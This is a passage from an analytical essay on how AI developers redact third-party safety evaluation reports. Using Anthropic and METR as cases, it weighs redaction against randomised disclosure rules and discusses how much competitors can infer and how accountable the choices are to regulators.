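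A company can also stop an evaluator from reaching a finding. Anthropic dropped METR's check on how it divides its compute before METR had reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. METR disclosed that the check had been dropped. Anthropic presumably knew roughly what the check would find, so its decision could be a clue to the result. But the company may have wanted to hide a small safety budget or to protect details of its training, and the public can't tell which.

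### Why nobody can prove that current practice is inferior

None of the companies discussed here has published a limit on what its reports may reveal about training, or the probabilities that link its training choices to its results. Anthropic's policy lists acceptable reasons for redaction, and METR's balancing test is whether the company struck a reasonable balance. A reader can use these qualitative criteria to judge whether a redaction was fair, but not to calculate how much a competitor's beliefs will change.

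Without these numbers, outsiders usually can't show that another rule would have been better. If a developer publishes plain verdicts and the crossing rates are 0.8 and 0.2, a competitor can reach 80% confidence, and a developer with a valuable recipe might prefer a more protective rule. If the rates are 0.30 and 0.25, an alarming verdict makes a competitor only about 55% confident, and a more complicated rule would be a waste of effort. The reports look the same to an outsider in both cases. Plain publication is also the best possible rule under any limit that permits it, so a critic can't call it a mistake without knowing what limit the developer wanted.

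Some losses are clear without these numbers. The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey was "<50% chance", so information was lost before anyone had to decide what to publish. An option such as "<1% chance", which METR recommended, would have given regulators more information about the danger while revealing almost nothing about training to competitors. Describing the missing answer correctly would also have had no drawback. Another likely loss is the part of the redacted passage that METR thought Anthropic could release.

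An evaluator that sees the full report could begin to supply the missing numbers. For each passage that the developer wants to redact, it could ask experts how much more likely the passage would be under the recipe used than under the main alternative. Their answers would be rough, but a passage that is only 1.2 times as likely probably doesn't need redacting on its own. The evaluator would still have to consider the document as a whole, because five independent passages with that ratio, all favoring the same recipe, would multiply a competitor's odds on that recipe by about 2.5.

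### The case for redaction

Redaction has practical advantages that the theory leaves out. Anyone can understand a marked gap with a reason beside it, and an evaluator can check that reason. In March, METR examined all five redactions, agreed with the decisions overall and corrected a label. To check a randomised rule, an auditor would have to inspect the recipe, the draw and the assumed crossing rates. A developer can redact without knowing those rates.

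It is also less fragile. A competitor that later tests the model learns nothing beyond what a plain verdict already revealed, but the same test after an "unresolved" report would reveal the recipe.

The public might also object to the zero-leakage rule. Under this rule, a random draw leads the developer to report 30 of the 50 dangerous models as "unresolved", even though it knows they are dangerous. If one of those models later helped someone make a weapon, the developer would have to explain that it had followed an approved procedure and that the random draw had kept it from reporting the danger. Few politicians would want to defend that. A court might also consider the report misleading, even if the developer had announced the rule beforehand. With redaction, a person decides which passages to remove, and a regulator can ask that person why.

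That accountability depends on the company answering. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Commons committee's first letter asked Anthropic for the full report or an explanation of each redaction. White gave the same reasons for every redaction and called the result "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". A regulator may also worry about speeding up other developers, but would still need to know which redactions serve safety and which serve only the company.

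A developer could decide which sections to redact before it knows the results, then redact those sections in every report. Readers could no longer infer anything from the choice of what to hide, and the developer could not cite a trade secret to remove a bad result after seeing it. An evaluator could read the redacted sections and say whether they change the conclusion, as METR now does. This approach would keep most of redaction's advantages, but it would sometimes hide harmless material and would not limit what the verdict reveals.
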